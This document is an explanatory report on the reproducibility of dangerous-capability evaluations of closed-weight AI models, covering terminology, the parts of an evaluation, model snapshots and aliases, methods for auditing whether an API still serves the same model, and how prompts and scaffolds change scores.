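# Methods, results and inferential reproducibility in dangerous-capability evaluations of closed-weight AI models

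## The three kinds of reproducibility and the parts of an evaluation

Companies that build the most capable AI models usually test them before release for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. Their results often influence the decision whether to release the model, and the public mostly learns of them from a document the company writes. The strongest models are also closed-weight, meaning that the developer doesn't release their parameters, the numbers that are set during training and determine how a model behaves. An outsider who doubts a published result therefore can't download the model and repeat the test.

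Scientists call this kind of checking reproducibility, but they have used the word for several things. Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016) reviewed the competing definitions in *What does research reproducibility mean?* and proposed three terms.

### Three meanings of one word

A study has methods reproducibility when its authors describe the procedures and data in enough detail that the procedures "could, in theory or in actuality, be exactly repeated", a phrase that *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis* (Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann, 2026) quotes from the 2016 paper. It has results reproducibility when an independent team runs a new study, matching the original procedures as closely as it can, and gets results that agree. It has inferential reproducibility when others draw qualitatively similar conclusions from either an independent replication or a reanalysis of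 the original data.

Grant, Wendt and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent, Open, and Reproducible Prevention Science*, describe inferential reproducibility as making knowledge claims of similar strength. Strength matters in safety testing because "the testers found no sign of the ability" and "the model lacks the ability" can both rest on the same score, though the second claim is much stronger.

Goodman and colleagues wanted new terms because the old ones were close to unusable. *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (Plesser, 2018) points out that "reproducible", "replicable" and "repeatable" mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech, and different fields had given them conflicting technical senses. In the early 1990s, the Stanford geophysicist Jon Claerbout used "reproduce" for running the same software on the same data, and his followers kept "replicate" for redoing the work from scratch.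 Analytical chemists already used "reproducibility" for how well measurements agree when other people take them in other laboratories. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) catalogued the literature and found that some authors made no distinction between the words, while the rest fell into two camps with opposite definitions.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, has defined "reproduced" and "replicated" both ways. It took its 2016 definitions from the science of measurement, then swapped the two terms in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) to match usage outside computing. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same input data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as consistent results across studies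 of the same question that each obtain their own data.

| Source of the terms | Rerunning the original materials | A new study with agreeing results | Others reaching the same conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodman and colleagues, 2016 | methods reproducibility | results reproducibility | inferential reproducibility |
| Claerbout and followers, from 1992 | reproducibility | replicability | no term |
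| ACM, 2016 to May 2020 | replicability | reproducibility | no term |
| ACM, since May 2020 | reproducibility | replicability | no term |
| National Academies, 2019 | reproducibility | replicability | no separate term |

The match is rough in places. The ACM reserves the term in the third column for teams that build all their own materials, whereas Goodman and colleagues ask a new team to stay as close to the original as possible. Heyard, Pawel and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, still found no universally accepted definition, and their own usage is close to the one the ACM abandoned. For AI safety testing, the best reason to prefer the 2016 terms is the last column, because people who accept the same test score often disagree about whether the model is dangerous, and the other vocabularies have no word for that.

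### Reproducibility and truth

Goodman and colleagues also warned that treating reproducibility as a surrogate for truth leads to misunderstandings. Goodman had made a similar point in a talk summarised in the National Academies' *Statistical Challenges in Assessing and Fostering the Reproducibility of Scientific Results* (2016). In his view, the goal is certainty about a finding, and reproducing the finding is a step towards it. How much certainty that adds depends on the study's design, so researchers give an observational study less weight than a clinical trial, even when the standard errors look the same.

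In one case from the talk, the cancer researcher C. Glenn Begley told the lead scientist of a published experiment that Begley's team had redone it 50 times without getting the published result. The scientist answered that the original group had done it six times, got the result once, and put it in the paper because it made the best story. Readers could have had a perfect account of the laboratory procedure and still not known about the other five attempts. A developer testing a model for dangerous abilities faces a similar temptation, but to report the run with the low score, because a low score makes the product look safer.

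A result can also reproduce every time and still mislead. Suppose a developer tests a model with its safeguards on, meaning the refusal training and filters that limit harmful answers. The model refuses all hundred questions about attack methods and scores zero, as it does whenever anyone repeats the test. The score reflects the safeguards, so it is almost no evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, and a user who gets around them may find the model very capable.

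### Why developers test before release, and what closed weights prevent

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who first see a model after its release cannot find a dangerous ability in time to prevent a bad deployment decision. Companies also use evaluation results to improve safeguards, and governments use them to spot emerging risks.

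Twelve leading companies also made written commitments by publishing or updating a safety framework in 2025, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). In one framework, the developer promises to assess how close each model comes to its "critical capability levels" (CCLs), the points at which an ability becomes a serious concern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that framework 10 per cent on third-party replication because it doesn't mention having the evaluations replicated.

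Replicating an evaluation of an open-weight model requires nobody's permission. Anyone with enough hardware can download the parameters, keep a copy indefinitely, retrain the model to stop refusing and examine its internal workings. With a closed-weight model, outsiders can do any of this only if the developer allows it. Otherwise, they can only send text to an interface and receive text in return, which Charnock and colleagues call black-box access. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and lets evaluators fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own data. White-box access gives full access to the internal states, although the parameters can remain on the developer's servers.

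The most basic problem for someone repeating an evaluation is probably that they don't control which model answers. The developer can update or withdraw a model at any time, and Charnock and colleagues count sustained access to one unchanged version among the conditions for independent replication. Safeguards are the other obstacle, because the developer may have tested a "helpful-only" version, which isn't trained to refuse harmful requests, while the public product refuses or filters the same questions. *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, a 2026 attempt to re-create reported security incidents with five current models, records that one developer's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 of the replications.

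Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving access. A helpful-only model would also help a malicious evaluator, and detailed access makes it easier to reverse-engineer the product. Charnock and colleagues think technical and legal controls can probably contain these risks. For now, though, the access a developer agrees to give limits how far an outsider can repeat a test.

### The parts of an evaluation

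According to *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), Goodman and colleagues expected their definitions to be clear in principle but elusive in practice. The definitions are easier to apply to an evaluation once it is divided into its parts.

A developer might worry that a person with no training in computer security could use its new model to break into a small business's network. To test this, the developer could set up 40 practice servers, each containing a hidden password, and let the model try to find the passwords. Even this simple test has eleven parts that someone has to decide on.

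| Part | In the example | Why it matters to someone repeating the test |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model: who might do what harm, and with what means | An untrained person, working alone with the model over a weekend, breaks into a small company's network | It determines which tasks, tools and budgets are realistic |
| Items | The 40 practice servers | Easier servers give a higher score |
| Snapshot | The model's parameters as they stood on one date | The product name may later point to different parameters |
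| Safeguards | A helpful-only version, with filters off | A refusal and a failure both count as zero |
| Prompt | One page of instructions, the same for every server | Different wording can bring out or hide an ability |
| Scaffold and tools | Software that runs the model's commands on the server and keeps its notes | The same parameters can do much better inside better software |
| Compute budget | At most 200 commands per attempt | A longer run leaves more room to recover from mistakes |
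| Sampling settings | Ten attempts per server, with a fixed amount of randomness in the model's choice of words | Randomness makes one attempt differ from the next |
| Grader | A program that compares the submitted password with the right one | A laxer grader passes more attempts |
| Summary statistic | The share of all 400 attempts that succeed | Other summaries of the same attempts give other numbers |
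| Decision rule | Below 20 per cent, the developer concludes that the model lacks the ability of concern | Another threshold can reverse the conclusion |

Most of these parts also appear in researchers' lists of what an outsider needs to know. Charnock and colleagues sort this information by how much a developer reveals by sharing it. They place the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer puts before the user's text) and a list of the model's tools under minimal disclosure, sampling settings under fuller disclosure, and the scaffold's design only under the most complete disclosure. That order is awkward for reproducibility because, as they observe, the scaffold can change performance significantly even when the underlying model stays the same.

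Vishwarupe and colleagues start from a claim and identify what a reader needs to check it. To check a statement that a model refuses 94 per cent of harmful prompts, a reader needs the prompts, the model version, the instructions for judging answers and the scoring rubric. To check a statement that outside testers found that a model gave no worrying help with chemical or biological weapons, the reader also needs the threshold and the reason for choosing it. Threat models and decision rules belong on such lists too, because without them a reader can't interpret the 20 per cent in the example. They are easy to leave off because they look like policy.

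### How the three kinds map onto the parts

Methods reproducibility covers all eleven parts. If a report doesn't describe one of them, whoever repeats the test has to guess, and a wrong guess can greatly distort the result. In genomics, Bora and colleagues discuss enrichment analysis, a routine method that finds which biological pathways stand out in a set of genes by comparing those genes with a background list. In a worked example, a background of the genes that the experiment could detect gave 207 significant pathways, and a background of all known genes added 601 false ones. Yet an earlier review found that 95 per cent of articles using the most common form of the method described their background list inadequately. An unreported scaffold or compute budget could distort the result of an AI evaluation to a similar degree.

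There is less evidence from AI research, but it points the same way. *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen, 2026) revisits an earlier project that tried to reproduce 30 highly cited AI studies, with an average success rate of 50 per cent. Among the 22 attempts where the original data were public, poorer documentation of the code was associated with less success (a rank correlation of −0.37), as was poorer documentation of the settings (−0.32). The written description of the experimental procedure had no significant relation to success, perhaps because nearly all the studies described it well. With so few attempts, these figures are rough. If they carry over to evaluations, a well-written description of the method is a poor substitute for the scaffold's code and the exact settings.

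With closed weights, an evaluation can also be repeatable in theory but not in practice. Goodman and colleagues' definition allows repetition "in theory or in actuality", and in most sciences the two are fairly close because a laboratory that has the protocol can usually buy the reagents. But a developer could publish every detail of the password test, including all the code, and then retire the snapshot, after which nobody outside the company could repeat the test.

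To test results reproducibility, an independent team makes a second set of 400 attempts. The team, its computers and the random draws will differ, but everything from the items to the summary statistic should stay the same, or as close to it as the team can manage. There is no single statistical standard for how close the two scores must be, and Heyard and colleagues counted 50 metrics for judging this. Published materials make such a repeat possible but cannot replace it. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a review of security studies, cautions that the availability of code and test cases doesn't establish that they are complete, that they run, or that anyone has used them to reproduce the result.

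Researchers call such a faithful repeat a direct replication. A conceptual replication tests the same claim by a deliberately different procedure. For the password test, that might mean building new servers, or recruiting untrained people and comparing those who have the model's help with those who don't. Following the psychologist Stefan Schmidt, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* describes direct replication as a guard against chance, flaws in the set-up and fraud, and conceptual replication as a test of the underlying hypothesis. In practice the two lie on a continuum, and a replication by an outside team that has the 40 servers but must write its own scaffold falls somewhere between them.

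The difference matters most when the second result disagrees with the first. If a direct replication of the password test scores 35 per cent where the developer had 10, the cause is luck, an error or an undisclosed difference in procedure, and the two teams can check the parts one at a time until they find it. If a test on new servers scores 35 per cent, both scores may be right, because the new servers may be easier. Agreement also means something different in the two cases. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, holds that researchers reproduce experiments and can only corroborate hypotheses, and would not count agreement from a different test as reproduction. For a claim about danger, corroboration may well be more valuable than reproduction, since real attackers will also face servers other than the developer's 40.

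Inferential reproducibility depends mostly on the threat model, the summary statistic and the decision rule. Suppose that 40 of the 400 attempts succeed. The developer calculates a success rate of 10 per cent, which is below the 20 per cent threshold, and concludes that the model lacks the ability. Another analyst takes the same 400 attempts and counts the servers that the model broke into at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a one-in-ten chance on every server and ten attempts at each, that is about 65 per cent, or 26 of the 40 servers. This is well above the threshold, so the analyst concludes that the model has the ability.

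The analyst and the developer both have the arithmetic right, but they assume different threat models. The analyst can argue that an attacker needs to succeed only once, and the developer that nine noisy failures would set off an alarm first. Another 400 attempts by a third team would not settle this disagreement. Vishwarupe and colleagues make a related distinction between descriptive claims, that a model achieves a certain score, and normative claims, that it is safe enough to release. A rerun tests the descriptive claim, but to check the normative one, a reader also has to know why the threshold is 20 per cent and not 5, and find the reason convincing.

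### What counts as "the same data"

All three definitions mention data or results, and for an AI model it isn't obvious which is which. In psychology or medicine, the data are what researchers record about their participants. By analogy, the data of the password test are its 400 transcripts, which record what the model received and produced in each attempt. Machine learning researchers tend to use "data" for what goes into the system, which here would be the 40 servers. "We reanalysed the same data" can therefore describe two different exercises, one using the same transcripts and the other using the same servers.

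One exercise is to score the stored transcripts again. This doesn't require access to the model, so it can be done even after the model has been retired. With a grader as simple as a password check, the second count should match the first exactly, and any discrepancy means somebody made an error. The other exercise is to run the model on the same 40 servers again. That produces 400 new transcripts, and because the model's choices are partly random, the count might be 37 or 46 without anyone having made an error.

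The clearest way to keep these apart is Gundersen's division of an experiment into data, outcome, analysis and interpretation. In Gundersen's example, a program learns to read handwriting. The images of digits are the data, the labels the program gives them are the outcome, the error rate is the analysis, and the claim that computers now read digits as well as people do is the interpretation. In the password test, the servers are the data, the transcripts are the outcome, the 10 per cent figure is the analysis, and the conclusion that the model lacks the ability is the interpretation. Rescoring repeats the analysis on the same outcome, while rerunning produces a new outcome from the same data.

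The established definitions handle this less well. Under the National Academies' wording, a rerun with the same servers and code seems to count as both reproducibility, because the input data are the same, and replicability, because the second team has obtained its own data. Restatements of Goodman's terms vary too. Grant and colleagues describe methods reproducibility as the ability to repeat the procedures on the same data and get the same results. Rescoring can meet that standard exactly, but a rerun generally can't if the model samples its answers at random, however good the developer's documentation is. It is therefore fairer to judge a rerun as a test of results reproducibility, with some allowance for chance variation.

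Another risk of rerunning an evaluation on a closed-weight model is that the second team may put the same items to a different model and never find out. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, a study of whether published analysis code still runs, warns that the "same data source" may supply different data if the source changes over time. Similarly, a developer can replace the model snapshot behind a commercial interface and keep the product name.

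## Identifying the model that was tested

To rerun an evaluation, an outsider has to find the same model, and a product name often isn't enough to identify it. The snapshot behind the name may have changed, and the name doesn't show which safeguards were on during the original test. The version that the developer tested may also never have gone on sale.

### Names, aliases and snapshots

Programmers request a model by name. Some names refer permanently to one snapshot, while others are aliases that the developer may later point at a different one. OpenAI's *Changelog* for July 2026, for instance, records that the alias gpt-5.6 points to gpt-5.6-sol. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation page *The next generation of Claude Models*, the company's aliases move to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release. A two-week evaluation that uses an alias could therefore start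 on one model and finish on another.

It is hard to tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Before its 4.6 generation, Anthropic put a date in each snapshot's name, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 has the same format as that alias, but Anthropic says it is a fixed snapshot and calls the opposite belief a common misconception. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page offers snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version", yet the only name it lists is the undated gpt-6-astra. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API without renaming it.

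Dates matter as well as names because an alias can point to different snapshots over time. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a user on OpenAI's forum asked when gpt-4o had started pointing to its August 2024 snapshot. Anyone trying to match an old result to a snapshot has the same problem if the result gives only the alias.

### Versions that only testers see

Developers sometimes test a near-final checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training has finished. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that earlier snapshots can differ substantially from the released model and are often less capable, so it asks that reports specify the version tested. An outsider who repeats the test on the released model may get a higher score even if the developer ran the original test correctly.

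Safeguards usually lower the score instead. In the password test from the previous section, the developer's helpful-only model succeeded in 40 of 400 attempts, or 10 per cent. Suppose an outsider repeats the test through the public interface, where a filter blocks 60 per cent of attempts at random. The same underlying ability would produce about 16 successes, or 4 per cent. The two scores are compatible because the developer measured what the model can do, while the outsider measured what the product will do for an ordinary customer.

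The outsider can partly correct for this by counting refusals. Sixteen successes among the 160 attempts that got through is 10 per cent again. But real filters probably block the most harmful answers, which are also the most likely to succeed, so the corrected figure would still be too low. Some safeguards are harder to notice than a refusal. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of unlearning, training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. A test might find no such knowledge even though a determined attacker could recover it. Charnock and colleagues note that access to the model's written reasoning helps evaluators tell a refusal from a real limit on what the model can do.

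It is more surprising when outside testers score the public product, with its safeguards on, higher than the developer scored a helpful-only version. The developer may have tested a weaker checkpoint or not tried hard enough to bring out the ability, or removing the safeguards may have damaged the model. McCaslin and colleagues point to OpenAI's report on o1, where the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them on two chemical and biological tests. They suggest that the extra training used to make a model helpful-only may reduce its performance. So a helpful-only score isn't automatically an upper limit, and it makes sense to test both versions.

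SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, uses pre-release snapshots as close as possible to the planned product. It also requests versions without safety filters or safety fine-tuning, and discloses which versions it had for each evaluation. Readers can then at least tell which scores a rerun on the public product should match.

### Changes around an unchanged snapshot

According to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform and do not change. This is a promise about the parameters, but a customer's request also passes through system prompts, filters and serving software, which can change while the parameters stay the same.

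*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples from 2025. The version of Grok on the social network X had three incidents involving altered system prompts, which xAI blamed on rogue employees or bad updates. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse and went unidentified for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

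A serving bug that affects 16 per cent of requests would matter little to a rerun of a test with one request per question. Even if every affected request failed, a score of 10 per cent would only fall to 8.4 per cent. Long evaluations, such as those in which an agent breaks into a server, are much more exposed to serving problems because each attempt involves many requests. If the bug struck each request independently, about 97 per cent of attempts with 20 requests would include at least one bad answer (1 − 0.84^20).

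Ordinary settings can also change a model's answers. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) notes that honest companies serving the same model choose different levels of randomness, penalties for repeated words and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. Even the developer's own interface to one open-weight model applied a presence penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words.

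### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

The best-known argument about a model changing while keeping the same name began with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the first version of the paper, the researchers asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 per cent in March to 2.4 per cent in June, and articles such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* brought these figures to a wide audience.

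All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) gave the same snapshots 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Each version therefore scored well on one kind of number and badly on the other, and in most cases neither checked the divisors. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that the test gave no evidence of lost capability. In slides from that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) added that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the capability.

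Chen and colleagues then revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent between snapshots, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that both were guessing. The choice of composites probably explains part of the disagreement with Kapoor and Narayanan, who had excluded numbers with factors below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where most composites have an obvious factor such as 2 or 3, and the March snapshot classified about 70 per cent of the composites in their test correctly.

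But the revised paper also supports their main point. Both snapshots were told to think step by step, but the June snapshot did not follow the instruction, and the average reply fell from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. Without that instruction, the March snapshot scored 59.6 per cent and the June snapshot 51.0. Most of the fall therefore came from the prompt no longer working. An outsider who reran the March test in June with the same prompt would have measured mainly the loss of the prompt's effect.

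Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to dangerous-capability testing, asking 100 sensitive questions, including how to make money while breaking the law. GPT-4 answered 21 per cent of them directly in March and 5 per cent in June. This drop doesn't show that the model had lost any knowledge.

An update released under an old model name could add capabilities as well as change behaviour. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which is expensive and never repeated, while cheaper fine-tuning shapes its behaviour. That was a reasonable rule of thumb in 2023, but it is less reliable now that developers use later stages of training to teach models to reason.

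### Testing whether it is still the same model

Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably identify it. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) reports experiments in which a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64 per cent of fresh conversations. Researchers instead compare patterns in models' answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect one set of answers from a reference and another from the interface under suspicion, then test whether both could have come from the same source. In their main experiments they used 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers to each, and stopped each answer after 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). They measured the similarity *k* of two answers by counting the positions where the tokens match. If *x* and *x′* are reference answers and *y* and *y′* come from the interface, the distance between the two sources is

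E[*k*(*x*, *x′*)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)],

where E means the average. The distance is zero when the sources are the same. It grows when answers resemble others from their own source more than they resemble answers from the other one.

With false alarms held to 5 per cent, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent against models that Gao and colleagues had watermarked, or compressed by storing the parameters less precisely. They then checked 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one company's interface to one model) that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models. Eleven gave answers that didn't match those produced with the parameters Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

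Later methods detect much smaller changes. Some interfaces return the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to likely next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", request one token, and compare the average log probabilities from two periods. To test this, they altered five small open-weight models in 58 ways each, by further training, adding noise or deleting parameters. They scored each method by how often it rated an altered model as more different than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. Their method scored 0.92 and Model Equality Testing scored 0.67. At one developer's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with log probabilities and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

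They also monitored 189 real endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This is mildly reassuring about pinned snapshots, but they deliberately set a high threshold for reporting a change, and only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on a large marketplace returned log probabilities.

For interfaces that return only text, the 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues uses prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely. With randomness set to zero, a model should always give its top token, but on these prompts tiny numerical differences between servers make the answer flip between the two. A small change to the parameters breaks the tie, and one of the answers disappears. Three samples from an even tie will all be the same a quarter of the time by chance, so the method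 averages over five prompts. It scored 0.90 on a similar set of altered models. During 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, it found eight lasting changes. The hosting company Together AI had announced one of them, in which requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model went to a different 14-billion-parameter one.

A more sensitive test may also react to harmless changes in settings. *API-TAIL* allows for a range of legitimate settings before raising an alarm. When its developers held two older tests to the same standard, neither could detect an endpoint that answered 10 per cent of 200 requests with a different model. Their own method detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons, but it requires a copy of the parameters.

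### What to compare with when the weights are closed

Several methods require a reference model that the auditor can run locally, which rules them out for closed-weight models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) also assumes such a model. Without the parameters, an auditor can compare an interface's answers with those from the developer's official interface or with answers saved earlier.

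The official interface is a good reference for detecting dishonest resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 third-party endpoints, 11 of which failed an identity check. The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) requires only query access to both the reseller and the developer.

Tian's method is designed for long conversations, in which a model tends to pick up the style of whatever model wrote the earlier turns. The auditor sends the conversation so far to the genuine model four times and ranks the reseller's reply among the four answers by how typical it looks. If the reseller is using the genuine model, its reply is equally likely to take any of the five places, so one low rank is weak evidence of substitution, but several in a row are suspicious. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as the genuine models, Tian detected 81 per cent of substitutions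 after four turns, with false alarms in 5.6 per cent of sessions without substitution.

None of this helps determine whether the developer has changed the model since publishing an evaluation, because the official interface is then what is being checked. The reference has to be a record from the time of the test. Gao and colleagues note that an earlier sample from the same interface can serve as the reference, and both of Chauvin's methods use one.

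| Method | What the auditor compares the interface with | Can it check a closed-weight developer's own interface over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from the parameters, or saved answers | Yes, with saved answers |
| Zhu and colleagues | A local copy of the model | No |
| *API-TAIL* | A local copy of the model | No |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | Saved log probabilities | Yes, if the interface returns them |
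| Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | Saved one-token answers | Yes, if the first token is visible |
| Tian | Fresh answers from the official interface | No |

A developer could therefore save a few hundred answers to harmless prompts during an evaluation and publish them with the results. This would require few resources and reveal nothing dangerous. It would work best for a snapshot that the public can also use. Saved answers from a helpful-only version would never match the public product, because that version has had different training and the log-probability method can detect even a single step of extra training.

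Saved answers may also go out of date. When Tian used references that were two to four days old, the test wrongly rejected 3 of 24 honest sessions, and Tian concluded that the gap was too long. This evidence is weak, since a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would wrongly reject at least 3 of 24 about 12 per cent of the time. Still, an alarm months after the answers were saved might mean only that the developer had changed its servers.

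Models that reason before answering are another difficulty. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identified models from one-word answers to requests such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". Across 165 models, the rates of false alarms and missed substitutions were both 7.3 per cent at the threshold that made them equal. But the study excluded models with compulsory hidden reasoning, because a different process produces their visible answers. Chauvin and colleagues' text-only method failed on two endpoints that hid the reasoning. Many of the models that matter most for dangerous-capability testing reason in this way.

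A passed identity test is also weak evidence that the safeguards are unchanged. A new filter that responds only to questions about pathogens would not change the answer to "x", but it could reduce a biology score to zero. Anyone rerunning a biology test therefore needs to record refusals, even when the model's identity seems settled.

### Retirement

Developers eventually withdraw their snapshots. In late 2025, Anthropic's *model deprecations* page listed 5 January 2026 as the tentative retirement date for Claude 3 Opus, about six months after Anthropic announced the retirement and 22 months after the date in the snapshot's name. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page also shows six months' notice for a group of image models scheduled for removal on 1 December 2026. In 2023, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, OpenAI kept its snapshots available for only a few months.

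Aliases can also leave customers unsure whether a model is being retired. A user in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* pointed out that OpenAI's list of shutdowns for 2026 included the alias gpt-4-turbo but not the snapshot it referred to.

A developer may keep a model's parameters after the shutdown date, when customers lose access. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the parameters of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. An evaluation of one of these models could therefore be rerun later, but only by Anthropic or someone it gives access to. The commitment doesn't clearly cover near-final checkpoints or helpful-only versions that only testers used, and the published scores may have come from those versions.

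If a developer restores an old snapshot, it will probably run on newer servers and software. Comparing its answers with those saved during the original evaluation would then be the best available way to check that the model still behaves as it did. If the developer has deleted the parameters, outsiders can rescore any surviving transcripts, but no new run can test the original result. Running the same items on the model's successor would measure a different model, which may well be more capable.

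## Prompts, scaffolds, tools and compute budgets

Two teams can test the same snapshot under the same safeguards and still get very different scores, because a model does better with good instructions, good software and plenty of time. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques, including prompts that encourage planning, tools such as a command line, scaffolds, and generating several answers to keep the best one. It also repeats an older estimate that the gain is comparable to using five to twenty times as much compute in training.

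Each technique adds settings that a second team would have to copy.

| Setting | What a second team needs to repeat it |
|---|---|
| Prompt and examples | The full text of every instruction, including those the scaffold adds, and any worked examples |
| Reasoning effort | The name of the setting, and the number of tokens it allows |
| Scaffold | The code at a fixed version, with its rules for stopping and for shortening long histories |
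| Tools | A list with version numbers, and a copy of the computer environment |
| Internet access | Whether it was on, which sites were blocked, and the dates of the runs |
| Token, turn and time limits | The limit, what counts towards it, and how many attempts reached it |
| Number of attempts | How many, whether they were separate, and what feedback the model got in between |
| Best-of-N selection | The number of answers, and the person, program or model that chose among them |
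| Fine-tuning | The training examples and settings, the starting snapshot, and permission to train it |

### Prompts and reasoning effort

Prompt and sampling settings affect scores even when the model only has to answer a question. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch AI compared four popular benchmarking libraries and found that they used different prompts and amounts of randomness. One model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, ranged from 74 to 80 per cent depending on the configuration. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, warns that rewording a request without changing its meaning can also make an agent fail.

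Part of a prompt is easy to miss because the scaffold often adds its own instructions. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, science, web browsing and customer service. In one benchmark, the instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent couldn't find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful. Models sometimes submitted an explanation of why they had no answer, which lowered their scores. A second team that copied only the benchmark's prompt would avoid this conflict and probably get a higher score without knowing why.

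Worked examples in a prompt can invalidate an evaluation's results. Kapoor and colleagues discarded all their results from one customer-service scaffold after discovering that its examples included actual tasks from the benchmark. Writing "We gave the model a few examples" would have described that prompt accurately without revealing the problem.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues found that higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. But "high" meant only 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models in their tests, and OpenAI doesn't publish the equivalent number for its own models. A later AISI experiment allowed 16,000 tokens per model call. The name of the setting therefore isn't enough to repeat a test, and Kapoor and colleagues' result may not hold for models that think for longer.

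### Scaffolds

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports a recent comparison of two scaffolds on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 per cent with CORE-Agent, a scaffold the leaderboard's researchers had built to compare models on equal terms. Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold for programming, and the researchers checked the results.

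| Model | Score with CORE-Agent | Score with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Fixing grading errors then raised Opus 4.5's score from 78 to 95 per cent, a gain unrelated to the scaffold. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists only one run for each of these figures. Of the benchmark's 45 tasks, Opus 4.5 solved 16 more in Claude Code, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, while Opus 4.1 solved four fewer, a difference that chance could easily explain. The team doesn't know what caused Opus 4.5's improvement in Claude Code, but suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or that detailed instructions written for weaker models may hold stronger ones back.

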